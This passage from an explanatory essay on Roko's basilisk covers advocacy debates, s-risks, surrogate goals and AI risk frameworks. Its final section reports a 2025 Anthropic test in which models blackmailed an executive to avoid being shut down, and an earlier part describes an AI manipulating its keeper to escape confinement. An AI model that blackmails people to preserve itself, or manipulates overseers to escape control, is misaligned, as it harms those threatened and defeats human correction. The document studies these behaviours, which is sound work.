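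He even suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and not say much about it themselves. In 2014, it was already hard to get people to accept that AI could cause human extinction. To take Roko's basilisk seriously, they also had to accept that a program can suffer and that a machine can influence people before it exists. A researcher who wanted an official to consider the extinction risk had good reason not to mention the other two claims. When editors added a section on weirdness points to LessWrong's page about the basilisk, one reader asked whether the section just meant that you shouldn't use the basilisk to start a conversation about AI risk.

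The blogger Ozy Frantz objected that saving up your weirdness could backfire. If you express only moderate opinions for years and then write a passionate defence of the importance of insect suffering, your readers, who came for the moderate opinions, will think you have gone crazy and hope you get over it. If you had looked weird from the beginning, you would have attracted readers who were open to new ideas.

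A commenter on Wildeford's post similarly argued that seeming normal does not help someone impress certain powerful people. The publisher John Brockman has said that the average person does not interest him, and Peter Thiel likes to ask people which of their beliefs almost nobody shares. Thiel was one of MIRI's early funders, which supports the commenter's point.

Katja Grace, who has also surveyed AI researchers about their expectations, took a position between the two. She thought weirdness often did harm, but how much depended on what you needed from people. To get a job or a hearing on a routine matter, you need nearly everyone to think you are basically all right. To sell a book or raise money for an unusual research organisation, you need a few people to like you a lot. A trait that puts off 90% of people and delights the other 10% would be a disaster in the first case but could be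 very helpful in the second.

Grace also noticed that a second weird opinion may drive away fewer people than the first. Suppose 1,000 people hear you argue for an unpopular cause and half of them stop listening. If you add two more causes and each drives away half of those who remain, you have 125 listeners left. But if all three causes put off the same people, you still have 500. Political opinions often put off the same people, because someone who likes one free-market policy tends to like the others.

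However, people who dislike you may come to dislike whatever you are promoting. This risk matters more to an organisation than to any one member. In Grace's example, someone who cares about both whales and bad haircuts might do best to promote both, but their whale charity would much prefer them to stick to whales.

Grace's distinctions explain the history better than the idea of a single budget does. A small institute that needed a few adventurous donors could tolerate a strange reputation, but a researcher who advises a government needs a whole committee to think she is sensible. The basilisk may put off a conventional computer scientist and attract someone who enjoys unorthodox ideas. The institute also had no control over the matter. Roko wrote the post, but people have held it against Yudkowsky and MIRI ever since.

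The idea of a weirdness budget can also hurt people. One effective altruist, who had always been considered odd and worried about it, had taken comfort in thinking that doing good did not depend on being liked. After the newcomer heard about weirdness points, soon after joining the movement, every odd habit seemed to harm the movement and make the world worse. The newcomer saw that this was an exaggeration but found it hard to stop believing it, and thought that such advice would most hurt autistic people and others who couldn't easily hide their differences.

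### The 2025 book and its critics

AI safety researchers still disagree about how to present their case. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander describes one side as incrementalists. They want to keep good relations with universities, companies and governments, and think a moderate tone will help. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, carefully tested language and might turn against AI if somebody made the case plainly. Alexander says each side sincerely believes its position and also happens to think its own message is better public relations.

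The basilisk is of little use to either approach. It would embarrass incrementalists in front of the officials they hope to persuade. MIRI is willing to alarm people, but it wants them to stop the development of superintelligence, and the popular version of the basilisk is an argument for helping to build one.

Critics have used the basilisk against Yudkowsky even though he left it out of the argument. One in the New Statesman (2025) denied that he was a serious person and listed his connections with Silicon Valley, including the joke about the basilisk that brought Musk and Grimes together. The critic thought the book was meant to "sane-wash" him for people who buy books at airports. West Coast Stat Views used the basilisk against the book on the grounds that the idea came from the website of one of its authors.

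The accusation of sane-washing shows a danger in Wildeford's advice. Once people know you have strange opinions, leaving them out looks like concealment. Grace also mentioned this, and thought that honesty about your other views could help people understand you, since one strange belief often makes more sense beside the rest. But Yudkowsky would have trouble applying Grace's advice to the basilisk, because he has never believed in it. He would have to explain an argument he rejects before making the one he wants people to hear.

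These reviews are evidence that the basilisk gives hostile critics something to use, but they don't show how many readers it puts off. A critic who already considers Yudkowsky a crank could have found other material in his writing, and someone who reads a review to find out whether the book is good might forget the basilisk by the next day.

### What the ridicule may have discouraged

One respondent to the 2016 survey made the opposite complaint, that people laughed so much at the basilisk that they stopped thinking about better ideas in the same area. Rob Bensinger raised a related worry when he announced the end of LessWrong's ban. Articles mocking the basilisk, he thought, could give the impression that only LessWrong users cared about Newcomb's problem, which philosophers had been arguing about for decades. He compared this to debunking string theory for readers who had never heard of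 it. Even if string theory was wrong, those readers might come away thinking that only the members of an amateur physics forum discussed it.

Computer scientists had also been working on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program to play for them. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs in LessWrong's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both submit this program get $10 each. If one of them switches to a different program, the other player's program will defect and the player who switched will get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

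This requires no unusual decision theory, because each player's choice of program causes the other program to act as it does. It also seems more practical than anything in Roko's post. Companies may one day let AI agents negotiate for them, and the agents might be able to inspect each other in ways that human negotiators can't. Tennenholtz's program would defect against a program that differed from it by a single comma. Later researchers have looked for programs that can recognise a cooperative partner with different code.

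It is hard to say how much the ridicule held this work back, because the survey respondent gave an opinion about the community, and nobody knows how many people would have taken up the subject without the basilisk. The research did continue, but mostly in technical papers that never mention Roko.

### Simulated minds as hostages

Bostrom discussed something close to Armstrong's threat in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), when considering why an AI might create conscious minds inside its own computations. Curiosity about human psychology could lead it to simulate people in great detail and delete them afterwards. It might also use simulated minds to bargain, threatening to mistreat them or promising to reward them in order to influence somebody outside. Or it might create simulations to make outsiders unsure whether they were simulated themselves, as Armstrong's AI does to Dave.

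Bostrom's AI, like the one in Armstrong's box, already exists and can state its terms. It could also hurt one hostage to show it was serious, but the person it threatens, like Dave, would still need some reason to think the hostages could feel anything.

Someone could create a digital mind, imprison it and mistreat it without anything being visible from outside the computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that society might need something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to monitor any hardware able to run them, including privately owned machines. To protect the owner's privacy, the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public, so all sides could check how it worked.

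Dave could use an inspector like this to find out whether the copies existed, and a government could use the same system to prevent anyone from taking simulated hostages. But the inspector would have to recognise a suffering mind, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Bostrom and Shulman also note that cryptography might make some activity easier to hide. A government with access to every computer could itself do a great deal of harm.

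Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks, has reversed Armstrong's idea to help victims. Suppose a hostile AI is torturing someone too far away for anyone to reach. A benevolent AI could create many copies of that person exactly as they are at one moment of the torture, then end every copy's pain. If a copy of you counts as you, the victim would then very probably find that the pain had stopped. The proposal relies on the same reasoning that makes Dave doubt he is the original, which is that he is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies. Anyone who rejects that reasoning will think the benevolent AI has helped only the copies, while the original victim suffers as before.

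### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote the most widely cited paper on s-risks, "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering", in 2017. They defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. They pointed out that earlier work on superintelligence had mostly treated human extinction as the worst case, and argued that civilisations, like individuals, can suffer fates worse than death.

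Most of the examples in "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" involve no threats. A superintelligence might run huge numbers of simple programs, some of which might be able to suffer. It might simulate human history in detail to learn about its own origins, and so recreate every famine and war with conscious victims. Wars between powerful civilisations could also cause suffering on this scale. The title mentions a cure because a superintelligence with good goals might prevent such suffering.

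These scenarios avoid the objection that torture would waste resources, because the suffering is a by-product of something the AI would do anyway. They still depend on the assumption that programs can have experiences, and nobody can say how likely the scenarios are. Sotala and Gloor argued for studying the subject and did not claim to predict any of this.

Sotala and Gloor were working at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Deliberate threats are a larger part of the centre's work than of their paper. Jesse Clifton wrote one of the centre's earlier research agendas, on why advanced AI systems might fail to reach agreements and end up harming each other or the people they represent.

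Part of the answer comes from ordinary political science. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning everything, each expects to get 60 from a fight (70% of 100, minus 10). Neither will accept less than 60, so a settlement would need 120, but there is only 100 to divide. They fight because at least one of them is too confident, even though both would prefer a fair settlement to the average result of the fight. Torture could enter such a dispute if one AI cared about people and the other threatened to hurt them to get a better deal.

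The table compares these ideas with Roko's argument.

| | Who receives the threat | Who makes it | Can the threatener communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | People who knew about existential risk and gave too little | A future AI | No, because it does not exist yet |
| Bostrom's simulated hostages | Anyone outside who cares about the hostages or might be one | An AI that is already running | Yes |
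| Most of Sotala and Gloor's s-risks | Nobody | Nobody | There is nothing to communicate |
| Conflicts the Center on Long-Term Risk studies | An AI, or the people it represents | Another AI, or people using one | Usually |

A few researchers at the centre have also worked on acausal cooperation, so the last row doesn't cover all of the centre's work. But they usually have in mind cooperation between two powerful AIs that understand each other well. A human donor who has read about the basilisk online doesn't meet that condition.

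### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, then at the Foundational Research Institute, explained surrogate goals, one of the safe Pareto improvements described earlier, with a deliberately pointless example. You design an AI to care about people in the ordinary way, but also to be strongly averse to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A solid sphere of that size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so nobody is likely to make one by accident.

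Suppose a hostile AI wants computing time from yours. If your AI had no surrogate goal, the hostile AI would threaten to torture a thousand simulated people. With the surrogate goal in place, it can threaten to make the platinum sphere instead, and your AI will be just as willing to hand over the computing time. Suppose also that negotiations fail one time in ten and the hostile AI then carries out its threat. In those cases, it now makes a useless platinum sphere instead of torturing a thousand simulated people. It still gets its computing time the other nine times, so it has no reason to object to the surrogate goal.

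For this to work, the sphere has to be at least as good a target as the people. If making the sphere takes more resources than running the simulations, the hostile AI will keep threatening people. If the sphere is too easy to make, everyone with a little platinum will start making threats. Your AI must also give in exactly as often as it did before. If it gave in to threats against people but not to threats to make the sphere, it would soon face threats against people again.

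The hostile AI also has to believe the aversion is real. Humans are bad at judging an AI's motives, as Soares argued in discussing promises, though another AI that could inspect the code might do better. And the surrogate goal has to survive later training and any changes the AI makes to itself. An AI that also cares about people might have reason to remove a preference that puts it at some disadvantage and helps nobody until a threat is carried out.

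A surrogate goal is a way to make one kind of disaster harmless if every attempt to prevent the blackmail has failed. It doesn't stop anyone from making threats, and its owner still gives in to them nine times out of ten. It also offers no protection from an AI that enjoys torture or causes suffering as a by-product. Nobody has yet tested it between AI systems with anything important at stake, but it is concrete enough for engineers to try in simple negotiations long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

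### What official reports and laboratories cover

These scenarios have little place in the reports that governments and companies use. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prepared the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society, and covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, job losses, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It has no category for simulated torture or for threats by AIs that do not exist yet.

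The AI companies' risk frameworks are narrower still. In 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Anthropic set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research, and Google DeepMind had a similar list that included harmful manipulation. An AI that persuaded its keeper to release it by claiming to have copied the keeper would fall under manipulation or loss of control, whether or not the copies were real.

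The omission does not prove that the authors considered such scenarios and rejected them. These frameworks focus on capabilities that a company can test for, and nobody has a test for whether a program can create a conscious copy of a person. Officials also have to deal with harms that are already happening. Anthropic has come closest to the concern about mistreated digital minds, though it was addressing possible mistreatment of AI by humans. In August 2025 it allowed some of its models to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had interests of their own.

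AI companies do study blackmail by their models. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, giving each model control of an email account. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of the runs. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In 2026 the company reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmailed anyone in this test, though newer models may recognise the scenario because it became famous. The experiment is good evidence that a model can find and use a threat without anyone suggesting it, but not evidence about simulated torture. The models used an ordinary secret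 against a man who, in the story, could read their emails and give them what they wanted. They did not have to create a mind, persuade him that he might be a copy, or influence anyone before they existed.
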